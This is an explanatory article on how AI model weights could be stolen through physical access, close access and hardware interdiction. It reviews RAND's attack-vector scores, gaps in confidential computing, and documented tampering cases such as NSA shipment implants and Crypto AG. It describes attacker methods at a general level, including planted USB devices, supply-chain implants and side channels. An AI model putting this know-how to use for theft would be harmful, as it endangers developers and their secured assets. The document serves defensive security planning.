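# Physical access, close access and hardware interdiction in threat models for AI model theft

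## What are physical, close-access and interdiction attacks, and what could they reach at an AI developer?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A thief can try to copy them over a network, but can also enter a building (physical access), work from close by (close access), or alter equipment before the developer receives it (interdiction).

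*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights attract thieves. The computing, data and research needed to train a frontier model cost a fortune. Running a stolen model takes some computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. The report also assumes that the weights of such models fill terabytes of storage. Sending that much data over a network takes time and creates traffic that a defender can spot, but the size does little to stop someone from carrying out a drive.

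### Routes to the equipment

A remote attacker sends data to the target's machines without going near them. Close access means working near a target without necessarily touching it, for example from a car parked within range of an office's wireless network, or from a neighbouring room with a receiver that picks up a computer's stray electrical emissions. Physical access means being able to touch the equipment, whether as a burglar or as a technician with a valid badge. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a product or service that the developer gets from someone else, such as downloaded software or shipped hardware.

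The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) separates "hardware attacks" from "physical attacks" because some attacks on hardware need no physical access. A hardware implant (a component or device added to equipment to give an outsider access or information) must be installed by hand, but the attacker may then use it from another continent. RAND calls each distinct way of advancing towards the weights an attack vector. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a real campaign typically chains several vectors.

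Hardware can be compromised by its maker, in transit, or after installation. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a study of a tampered high-security USB drive, draws roughly this distinction, which affects what a defender can check.

- **By the maker.** Someone involved in design or production builds the malicious part in. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) gives the case of hostile logic inserted into a device's circuitry during manufacturing. The buyer may have no clean unit to compare with, because the altered version is the product.
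- **In transit.** This is interdiction: intercepting equipment on its way to a buyer, altering it and sending it on. *PA-Boot* (2022), a paper on checking a server's processors at start-up, describes an adversary who opens a shipment, replaces or adds chips, repackages it and lets it continue to the recipient. Here a genuine design does exist, and a careful buyer can at least look for departures from it.
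- **After installation.** An intruder or an insider adds a device to a working machine, or swaps the machine for a doctored one. The attacker has to get inside the site, but can choose a machine already known to handle weights.

### One server from factory to scrap

An AI server is an assembly of many computers, and its parts have their own supply chains. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators (the specialised processors that train and run models), lists 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 central processors in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, along with network cards, data processing units and the switch that joins the GPUs.

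In the first stage, chip fabrication, the accelerator's designer lays out the circuit, often with other firms' software tools, a foundry manufactures the chip, and a packaging plant joins it to its memory. A contract manufacturer then solders the finished chips to circuit boards along with many minor parts. According to *PA-Boot*, chip and board designers produce only a small portion of the components themselves and rely on outside suppliers, contract manufacturers and distributors for the rest. This outsourcing spreads the work across regions with uneven oversight, which *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025) links to the risk of unauthorised changes during manufacturing and assembly.

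Next, a server manufacturer or specialist integrator fits boards, drives, power supplies and cooling into a chassis, and often the chassis into a rack. Its staff load the first firmware and, in many cases, the certificates the machine will later use to check its operating system. The machine then passes through freight forwarders, airlines, hauliers, warehouse workers and, at borders, customs officers. The buyer usually sees very little of the shipping.

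At the loading dock, receiving staff and contractors match crates to orders. The crates may then wait in a storeroom. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* identifies storage as one of the places where an attacker can swap a device for a visually identical counterfeit. Technicians, who often work for a cloud company rather than the AI developer, move the equipment to its rack and cable it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for serving a model to customers, in which the developer controls the software on rented accelerators while the cloud company owns and operates the servers and the links between them. A developer that rents may therefore have no employees in the server's chain of custody.

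Repairs give more people physical access to the servers. At the scale of modern AI data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Technicians and the manufacturer's field engineers therefore open machines routinely. Spare parts arrive by their own freight route, and faulty boards go back to depots. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* lists repair and rework stations among the opportunities for tampering. When a server is retired, a reseller or recycler receives it, along with any data still on its drives.

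Guo and Tomlinson call the AI hardware supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", and blame intense demand for AI equipment, which has shortened product cycles. This is a general judgement, and they don't give a count of incidents.

### What lies beneath the operating system

A new server holds no model weights during shipping, so an attacker who tampers with it at that stage has to plant something that will survive the buyer's checks, start working later and get data out. Much of the interest is therefore in parts that the operating system does not control.

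Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips that runs beneath the operating system. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers all have it, and reinstalling the operating system does not remove it. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server board, with its own network connection. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. Anyone who takes over the BMC can do what administrators use it for, including restarting the server, changing its start-up settings and installing new firmware.

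Checks on all these parts start from the root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct. On Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, it includes a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The device uses this key to sign a report of what hardware and firmware it is running, a process called attestation. In NVIDIA's procedure, a verification service compares the reports from the GPU and the central processor with a list of known-good values. The server receives secrets, such as the keys that decrypt a model, only if the reports match those values.

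How useful attestation is depends on how the hardware was compromised. If someone replaces a GPU's firmware in transit, the chip's fused key is still genuine, so the attestation report may expose the change. But if the chip's maker, or someone who has infiltrated it, has corrupted the root of trust, every report that depends on it is worthless.

### Where the weights are, and where they lie open

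RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation's site. The weights follow a similar path in each. They are stored as files in a storage system. When a model starts up, the server reads them into host memory, the ordinary memory of its central processors, and sends them over an internal link called PCIe to the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory. They stay there while the model is serving users. Large models span several accelerators, which exchange data over a fast link (NVLink in NVIDIA's machines), and several racks, connected by a network such as InfiniBand.

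Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that organisations often encrypt data in storage and on the network but not while a computer is using it. The weights are then plaintext in host memory and on the links between components. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, those who can read them there include someone with physical access.

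Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. It uses hardware features to keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator while the data is in use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that an engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts whatever is written to the protected part of host memory. Data bound for the GPU passes through a shared staging area, but only in encrypted form.

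| Where the weights are | When | Usual state | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | At all times | Often encrypted | Storage encryption still needed |
| Host memory | While a model loads | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| PCIe link to the accelerator | While a model loads | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | As long as the model runs | Plaintext | Access restricted; accounts of encryption conflict |
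| NVLink between accelerators | When accelerators exchange parts of a model | Plaintext | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |
| Network between racks | When machines exchange parts of a model | Depends on the operator | Needs protection of its own |

Accelerator memory matters most because it holds the weights for most of the time they are in use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell chips encrypt this memory, but its experiments could not include them because no cloud company yet offered them in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they assumed this protection and measured only how much it reduced speed. Jain and colleagues disagree. They say that confidential computing restricts who may read the memory but leaves its contents in plaintext, because a GPU reads the weights constantly and decrypting them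 each time would slow it too much. Their account is more specific and gives an engineering reason, so a cautious defender should plan on plaintext. A thief would still have difficulty reaching the memory, because it sits in the same package as the accelerator and not in a module that can be pulled from a socket.

NVIDIA's design is meant to stop what Nertney and Mandakolathur call basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic on a link by inserting a device called an interposer. NVIDIA puts what they call "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

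Confidential computing protects only the servers that use it. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most inference, the running of trained models, takes place without it, and they blamed a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20%. On well-configured Blackwell servers, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only about 1 to 3% for inference, compared with 30 to 40% with poor settings, and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. The slowdown is now a weak reason to leave weights exposed during inference, though it is a stronger one during training. The technology can also protect more hardware than before. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected domain that covers an entire Vera Rubin rack, including the links inside it.

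### Who might try

How serious each of these openings is depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. The classes describe single operations, so the same state may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with | Examples |
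|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
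| OC4 | About 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

Specialists in physical operations first appear in the definition of OC4. The lower classes consist of information security people, except for the OC3 insider, who may already have a badge. Amateurs can afford some tools for physical attacks. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device, though someone still has to plug it in. Altering hardware in the supply chain is more demanding, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts thought it substantially harder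 for OC1 and OC2, which lack the necessary physical access, manufacturing relationships or persistence.

The budgets cover one specific operation and exclude what the attacker has already built, so those at the top of the scale need careful reading. RAND warns that a state with existing capabilities pays far less for its next attack than the cost of developing the method from nothing. An agency that already had people and workshops for intercepting freight could therefore intercept one more server shipment at modest cost.

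Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL1 or SL3 can likely thwart operations of the matching class, and a system at SL2 or SL4 can likely thwart most of them. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

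## How do AI weight-theft catalogues list and rate these routes?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors and estimates how likely each of five attacker classes, from OC1 to OC5, is to succeed with each vector. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, adapted the list to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

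### How RAND chose and rated the vectors

The 2024 list has nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. A fifth covers AI-specific attacks, and a sixth, human intelligence, covers recruiting or pressuring people. Attacks that involve hardware or proximity fall mostly into the other three, which are "nontrivial access to data or networks" (for example, through eavesdropping or stray emissions), unauthorised physical access, and supply chain attacks.

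RAND counted an action as a vector only if it brought the attacker directly closer to copying the weights. It therefore left out training-data poisoning, which is less likely to be part of a theft. It also chose not to organise the list by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of observed attacker behaviour, because the list had a narrower purpose.

RAND searched for a successful real-world attack using each candidate vector, and included the vector if it found one. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and vectors for which several experts testified to real cases that are not public. Under the last rule, RAND included a few advanced methods used by states, and readers cannot check the evidence for them. RAND applied the test to each vector as a whole, so one documented software attack is enough to admit everything a broad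 vector covers, even hardware attacks.

RAND interviewed 32 experts:

- six government national security staff who specialise in information security
- six information security experts from industry
- eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies
- six other senior staff from those companies
- four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies
- two specialists in insider threats.

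None of these groups consists of specialists in hardware or break-ins, though some of the government staff may have had that experience.

The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores, then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rough summaries of opinion, not arithmetic averages.

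RAND disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times. This rule mostly excludes estimates that understate what attackers can do. Successful spies keep quiet, so a lack of public cases can't refute a claim that an attack is easy.

### What a score from 1 to 5 means

Each score stands for a range of probabilities of success: 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are easy to misread, especially for physical attacks, because Nevo and colleagues defined success narrowly.

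They assumed that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, roughly SL1, plus any particular defence that the vector targets, such as a tamper-resistant chip. The scores are therefore not forecasts for a frontier developer with servers in a guarded data centre, which should do better against a burglar.

An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Getting code running on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count. A score of 5 for tampering with equipment would not mean an 80% chance of losing the weights, since the attacker may still have to find them and get terabytes of data out. Multiplying the scores for several steps doesn't give the chance of a complete theft either, because each score already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier attacks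 that step depends on.

A high score requires that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that they would do so despite the cost and risk. Physical operations often carry a greater risk of arrest than hacking from abroad, so one may score low even if the attacker could carry it out.

Each score also describes a single operation, but the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If an attack has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Independence is a better assumption for attempts spread over many companies or shipments than for repeated break-ins at the same building, where the first failure would alert the guards.

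The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 has the most practical effect. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible, and generally introduced the defence against a vector at the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers score above 1. It described a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but an attack with that score could still succeed almost one time in five.

### The physical and supply-chain scores

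Nevo and colleagues gave the following scores to the seven physical vectors and the three supply-chain vectors.

| Category | Vector | What the attacker does | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Reaches a server or other device by breaking in, impersonating someone or working as a cleaner or repairer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
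| Physical | Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaves USB drives or similar devices for employees to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical | Physical access to devices in other locations | Reaches company devices in homes, hotels, airports or public places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical | Evasion of physical access control systems | Defeats digital locks, cameras or alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
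| Physical | Penetration of physical hardware security | Gets secrets out of devices built to resist tampering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | Sends trained agents who may use violence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical | Military takeover | Seizes the site with soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the organisation uses | Compromises hardware, software or services that the developer gets from others | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
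| Supply chain | Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase | Compromises outside code that the developer builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | Compromises a firm that already has access to the developer's data or systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The planted USB device is the only physical vector that scores above 1 for amateurs. RAND mentions a roughly $80 drive that types commands into any computer it is plugged into. The attacker can avoid entering the building by leaving the drive in a car park for an employee to carry inside.

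The score for direct physical access rises from 1 for OC2 to 3 for OC3, probably because OC3 includes insiders and RAND scored each class by the member most capable of the attack in question. An employee with a badge can reach a server much more easily than a gang of hackers with a million dollars, so the score does not show how RAND would rate the gang alone. The vector also includes recovering storage devices that a company has thrown away without wiping, which requires little skill.

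For OC4 and OC5, devices away from the office score higher than sensitive systems on the premises. States can inspect a traveller's laptop at an airport under the pretext of a security check, and they have people who can get into hotel rooms. Even a laptop without the weights may hold credentials that lead to them, and obtaining those would count as success.

Military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, but for a different reason. RAND says that seizing a data centre would not be too difficult for a state, whose soldiers train for harder targets, but the enormous cost and likely retaliation are deterrents. The scores therefore reflect reluctance in the circumstances of 2024, and a war could change them without any improvement in technique.

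The state scores also mostly assume a foreign government that wants to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that protecting weights is significantly harder for a developer whose own government has a history of running such operations domestically. A domestic agency may be able to send officials into the developer's facilities openly.

The seven physical vectors average 2.0 for OC3, 2.7 for OC4 and 3.9 for OC5. The fifteen vectors in the four ordinary hacking categories average 3.0, 3.8 and 4.2. The gap between the two groups is much smaller for OC5, the class for top-priority state operations, than for OC3 or OC4. These averages weight all vectors equally, although some matter more than others.

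Nevo and colleagues say that eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5. However, nine vectors fit this description in their own scoring. Four are physical: evading access control systems, penetrating hardware security, armed break-in and military takeover. The others are side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from emissions such as radio signals or heat), reconstructing a model's weights from its answers, backdoors in access control products, placing a trained agent as a job candidate, and gaining leverage over the whole organisation. Their report's summary gives a looser figure of "about a dozen" vectors that only states can use.

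None of the three supply-chain vectors is among the nine. A criminal group seems to have a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding with tampered equipment, though that interpretation depends on what RAND included under "equipment". The same group apparently could not open a tamper-resistant chip.

### Where hardware ends up in the list

RAND lists altered hardware under the attack vector "services and equipment the organization uses". This vector covers computers, GPUs, printers, security keys and the wiring in the walls, as well as operating systems, code repositories, chat applications, video conferencing and web browsers. Its examples include the SolarWinds hack, an attack on widely used software, and alleged Chinese tampering with server hardware.

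All of these share one set of scores. An attacker going through "services and equipment" will usually pick the easiest item, and breaking into a software supplier requires no contact with a shipment. The 4 for OC3 may therefore be entirely due to software. A defender can learn very little from that score about whether a criminal group could open a crate of servers, alter a board and reseal the packaging.

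Compromised GPUs also fall under one of the AI-specific vectors, "intentional ML supply chain compromise" (ML stands for machine learning), which covers GPU hardware, data labelling, machine-learning software and the model itself. RAND calls this vector a variation on the supply-chain category and suggests that it may require less skill at finding vulnerabilities, because machine-learning infrastructure is poorly secured. All three of RAND's examples are attacks on software. The vector has the same scores as "services and equipment" (1, 2, 4, 5 and 5), but RAND marked it as one whose nature could change very rapidly.

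The double listing therefore makes no difference to the score for a GPU altered in transit, but other hardware attacks get very different scores depending on where they are filed. Suppose a manufacturer builds a backdoor into the root of trust that determines whether a server may receive the keys to a model. As compromised equipment, this attack would score 5 for OC5, a chance of more than 80%. It also fits another vector, "intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols, or products (in the access control system)", which scores only 2, a chance of 20 to 40%. RAND acknowledges that the two vectors overlap and separates them by purpose. Backdoors weaken the access control itself, while supply-chain attacks are usually meant to get code to run, but a corrupted root of trust could do either.

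Bribing a technician to install an implant is similarly hard to classify. It could count as direct physical access, which scores 3, 3 and 4 for OC3, OC4 and OC5, or as "bribes and cooperation", which scores 4, 4 and 5.

RAND has no separate category for close access. It places side-channel attacks, eavesdropping and wiretaps under nontrivial access to data or networks, and lists fake wireless networks among its examples for planted portable devices. Side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, while eavesdropping and wiretaps score 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. An attacker could use a side channel to steal a short key that decrypts the weights. Many people consider it infeasible to leak the full weights this way, because they are so large and the channel carries so little data.

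The categories overlap because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, some group attacks by target, some by method and some by the access they require. An intercepted server involves all three. This arrangement is convenient for introducing the range of threats to people who don't work in security, which was one of RAND's aims. It is less suitable for checking that a company has covered each threat, because the company could vet its software suppliers thoroughly, consider "services and equipment" dealt with, and never inspect a server.

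### Where the experts disagreed

Experts' opinions varied relatively little on the four hacking categories but a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks. Side-channel attacks were among the most disputed topics, as was whether anyone has a large, ready supply of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). Most experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was highly uncertain.

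Nevo and colleagues also found much closer agreement about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Both sources of disagreement affect the scores for physical and supply-chain attacks by states, so these scores are the least reliable in the list. Developers need them to decide whether to defend against interdiction.

RAND gave one score for each combination of vector and attacker class, without a range, so readers cannot tell how widely the experts disagreed. OC4's score of 3 for direct physical access could mean that all the experts thought the chance was about even, or that half thought it easy and half thought it nearly impossible. A company would have reason to plan differently in each case.

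RAND notes that the disputed vectors tend to lie outside digital security, attract little academic research, or be used by few attackers. Lack of evidence is therefore a likely cause of the dispute. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that counting detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks, and that its own assessments may be too low.

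That is a good reason not to treat a lack of known cases as proof of safety, but it doesn't establish how much higher the scores should be. An expert who relies on secret cases can't show them to a sceptical colleague, so the two may disagree as much after the workshop as they did before it.

The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk that deserves considerable effort. This matters for the physical vectors too, because an insider already has some of the access that an outsider would have to gain by burglary.

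### The 2026 catalogue

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the nine categories and listed 44 vectors. Each vector had to meet five criteria: bring an attacker directly closer to the insights, be feasible or supported by evidence, require different defences from the other vectors, differ from the 2024 version or need adapting, and be clearly distinguishable from the others by security professionals.

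The newer catalogue lists six of its vectors as new and the other 38 as inherited. The 2024 total was also 38, but this is a coincidence, because the newer catalogue drops or merges some of the old vectors and gives separate entries to attacks that had none before. Intentional ML supply chain compromise no longer has its own entry. Among the vectors, GPUs are now named only under "services and equipment", although the AI-specific category still covers existing flaws in machine-learning hardware.

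The physical category grew from seven vectors to nine, adding the removal of devices and storage, and shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person). Removal is relevant to weights because a thief can walk out with a drive. Shoulder surfing is relevant mainly to insights, which may be short enough to read or overhear.

The same difference explains why the category of nontrivial access to data or networks grew from three vectors to nine. The additions are largely close-access methods, such as watching a room through its windows, recovering speech from the vibrations of objects, and attacking network equipment by radio. A photograph of a whiteboard may reveal an entire algorithmic idea but can't contain terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that such surveillance matters for weights only as a step in a much more complex operation. The longer list therefore isn't evidence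 that weights have become more exposed to close access.

Interdiction is now explicitly described as an advanced adversary adding surveillance mechanisms or backdoors to equipment while it is being shipped or stored awaiting shipment. The attacker could target a whole product line or only particular units bound for a particular customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use the word for changes made in the factory, during final assembly or between production lines. The manufacturer, the carrier and the integrator may all be unaware of the tampering.

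The report still lists this description under "services and equipment", along with chat software. By the report's own test, it probably deserved a separate entry. Inspecting a circuit board is a different defence from auditing a software package, the report recommends separate measures for the two, and security professionals can tell them apart.

The experts also gave software supply-chain attacks, such as poisoning an open-source machine-learning component, high scores for every class of attacker, even OC1 and OC2, for which they thought hardware compromise was much harder. In 2024, RAND had given equipment and outside code the same scores, 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. Part of the change may be because the later ratings concern insights, which are spread across many more machines than weights are. But the 2024 equipment scores could not have shown a difference between hardware and software,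 because that attack vector included both.

Another new entry in the supply-chain category, "front operations and ruses", covers fake suppliers and contractors that OC4 or OC5 attackers set up to gain access over time. A front company that sells hardware could alter the equipment before shipping it, so it would not need to intercept anything.

The 2026 report refers readers to its Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among groups of staff), and neither it nor the report's list of tables contains them. Only the verbal findings are available, and they compare hardware with software for the weakest attackers but give no figure for hardware tampering by OC3, OC4 or OC5. Neither RAND catalogue, then, gives a separate estimate of how likely a state is to succeed with interdiction.

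Even if the missing scores were available, a direct comparison with 2024 would be difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in one place that experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5 by the 2024 method, and in another that experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If the second account is right, a 5 means that nearly all the experts thought an attack feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant that the attack would work more than 80% of the time. Experts could all agree that a state can intercept a server and still think that most attempts would fail.

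The group was also small. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of them in person, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. The participants included three specialists in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks, so the judgement about hardware may rest on very few people's detailed knowledge. The group was most worried about human intelligence, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation.

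The later study may help explain the disagreement that Nevo and colleagues reported. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielding rooms against stray emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of operations that the others don't, or their careers may have accustomed them to protecting secrets almost regardless of cost. Either way, a developer that consults only one of these groups is likely to get a one-sided estimate of the physical threat.

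## What is documented about hardware intercepted or altered before delivery?

There is no public case of anyone stealing AI model weights through hardware they intercepted or altered before delivery. But intelligence agencies have tampered with equipment this way for other purposes, and some of the best evidence comes from their own files.

The labels in the table show how well outsiders can check each case. "Documented" means the operator's record or admission is public, or independent experts have examined the altered item. "Reported" means the claim rests on unnamed or second-hand sources and nobody responsible has confirmed it. "Officially alleged" means a government has made the accusation without publishing proof. "Disputed" means the supposed victims deny it.

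| Case | Alteration | Stage | Responsible | How it became public | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices for Syria's telecoms operator | Implants that contact the NSA | In transit | NSA | Leaked newsletter | Documented |
| Equipment for a secure telephone network | Implants that contact the NSA | In transit from a Chinese manufacturer | NSA | Leaked slide from 2013 | Documented |
| Conference discs, 2009 | Malware | Probably in the post | Equation Group | Analysis by the security firm Kaspersky, 2015 | Malware documented, interception inferred |
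| Crypto AG cipher machines | Weakened encryption | Design | CIA and West German intelligence | Internal histories that journalists obtained, 2020 | Documented |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Explosives in the batteries | Manufacture | Israel | The explosions, then an Israeli admission | Documented |
| Computers and fax machines for Senegal | Access for French intelligence, method unknown | Supply | France | Leaked American intelligence wiki | Reported |
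| Supermicro server boards | Extra chips | Manufacture | Chinese military, according to Bloomberg | Bloomberg, 2018 | Disputed |
| AI servers | Hidden location trackers | In transit, exact point unknown | US authorities | Reuters, 2025 | Reported |
| Nvidia H20 chips | Tracking and remote shutdown | Design | Nvidia, according to China's regulator | Regulator's statement, 2025 | Officially alleged, denied |

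### The NSA's interceptions

The clearest description of interdiction is in *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal newsletter of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014 from files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, where its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on to their original destination. A photograph shows staff carefully opening a package. The article doesn't say whether the beacons were extra components or altered software.

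In one operation, the NSA knew the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon contacted the agency. NSA analysts explored the network and discovered that the backbone also carried Syria's mobile telephone traffic. The agency was soon extracting call records automatically, including who had called whom and where the callers were. It then reached other mobile networks in the region and a switch that gave it the content of calls.

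An interceptor doesn't need to know exactly where a device will end up. The NSA altered equipment for an important customer and worked out afterwards how useful it was. An AI developer's servers could be harder to exploit, because the developer can restrict what a machine holding weights may contact, whereas a backbone router has to connect to the outside world. Terabytes of weights are also far more data to extract than call records. A beacon could still help a thief get credentials or a way into a better-placed machine.

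The second operation was against a network for classified telephone calls. According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a 2019 survey of the Snowden files, the NSA intercepted at an "overseas location" an order from a manufacturer in China and added beacons. The presentation also highlighted what the agency had learned about how the target bought its hardware, which would help with future operations. Purchase orders and delivery schedules are therefore worth protecting, even though they contain nothing secret about the technology.

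In a leaked catalogue, the NSA (2008) offered its operators a hardware implant for a commercial HP server, installed with software while the server was in transit. If the target removed the software, the operators could use the hardware to get back in, find out why it was missing and reinstall it. The NSA also listed an implant for a computer's BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Someone without technical skills could install it on an intercepted machine from a USB drive. The catalogue shows that these tools existed but not where the agency used them.

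The Intercept (2014) reported from other leaked files that the NSA had people in China, Germany and South Korea, all of which make telecoms equipment, working on "physical subversion" of networks and devices. It also reported that the agency had undercover operatives who gained access to the communications industry. The files do not show which products, if any, these people altered in a factory.

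### Cisco's decoy addresses

Photographs showed NSA staff opening a box from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Schneier (2015) recounts in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, complained to President Obama.

Cisco also began shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them, so that an agency would not know which boxes to open. Its security chief, John Stewart, described the practice in March 2015, in remarks reported in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Some customers avoided the carrier altogether by driving to a distributor to collect their hardware.

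Decoys only work against an attacker who picks out shipments by their destination. They don't prevent tampering at the factory, and Stewart conceded that some risk would always remain. Decoys also seem poorly suited to AI servers. Few organisations buy racks of accelerators by the hundred, and the racks must go to a building with enough power and cooling, so an intelligence agency could probably identify the buyer whatever the label. Spare parts and ordinary network equipment would be easier to disguise.

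Cisco searched its routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart said the company didn't know what the NSA's devices might look like. The search is therefore weak evidence that the routers contained none.

### Discs sent to scientists

Interdiction can also target ordinary items such as discs. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described malware from a highly skilled group it called the Equation Group. Some victims had attended a scientific conference in Houston in 2009 and later received a CD of conference material by post. The disc carried the group's malware along with the expected files.

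Kaspersky had the malware, so its existence is well established, but how it got onto the discs is less certain. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had probably intercepted the discs in the post and swapped them for infected copies, but someone could also have infected them before they were posted. Kaspersky did not name a government, although many researchers associate the group with the NSA.

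The recipients had good reason to trust the disc because they had attended the conference and were expecting material from it. The attackers did not need access to the recipients' offices. AI developers run their own conferences and receive plenty of evaluation hardware and promotional gifts, which are rarely checked the way a server is.

### When the supplier works for the attacker

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world for decades. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from internal histories of the operation, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines designed so that their codebreakers could read messages that customers thought were secure. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

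The weakness was part of the genuine product, so the customers had no clean machine to compare theirs with. A developer would have the same problem if an intelligence agency controlled the company that made its root of trust.

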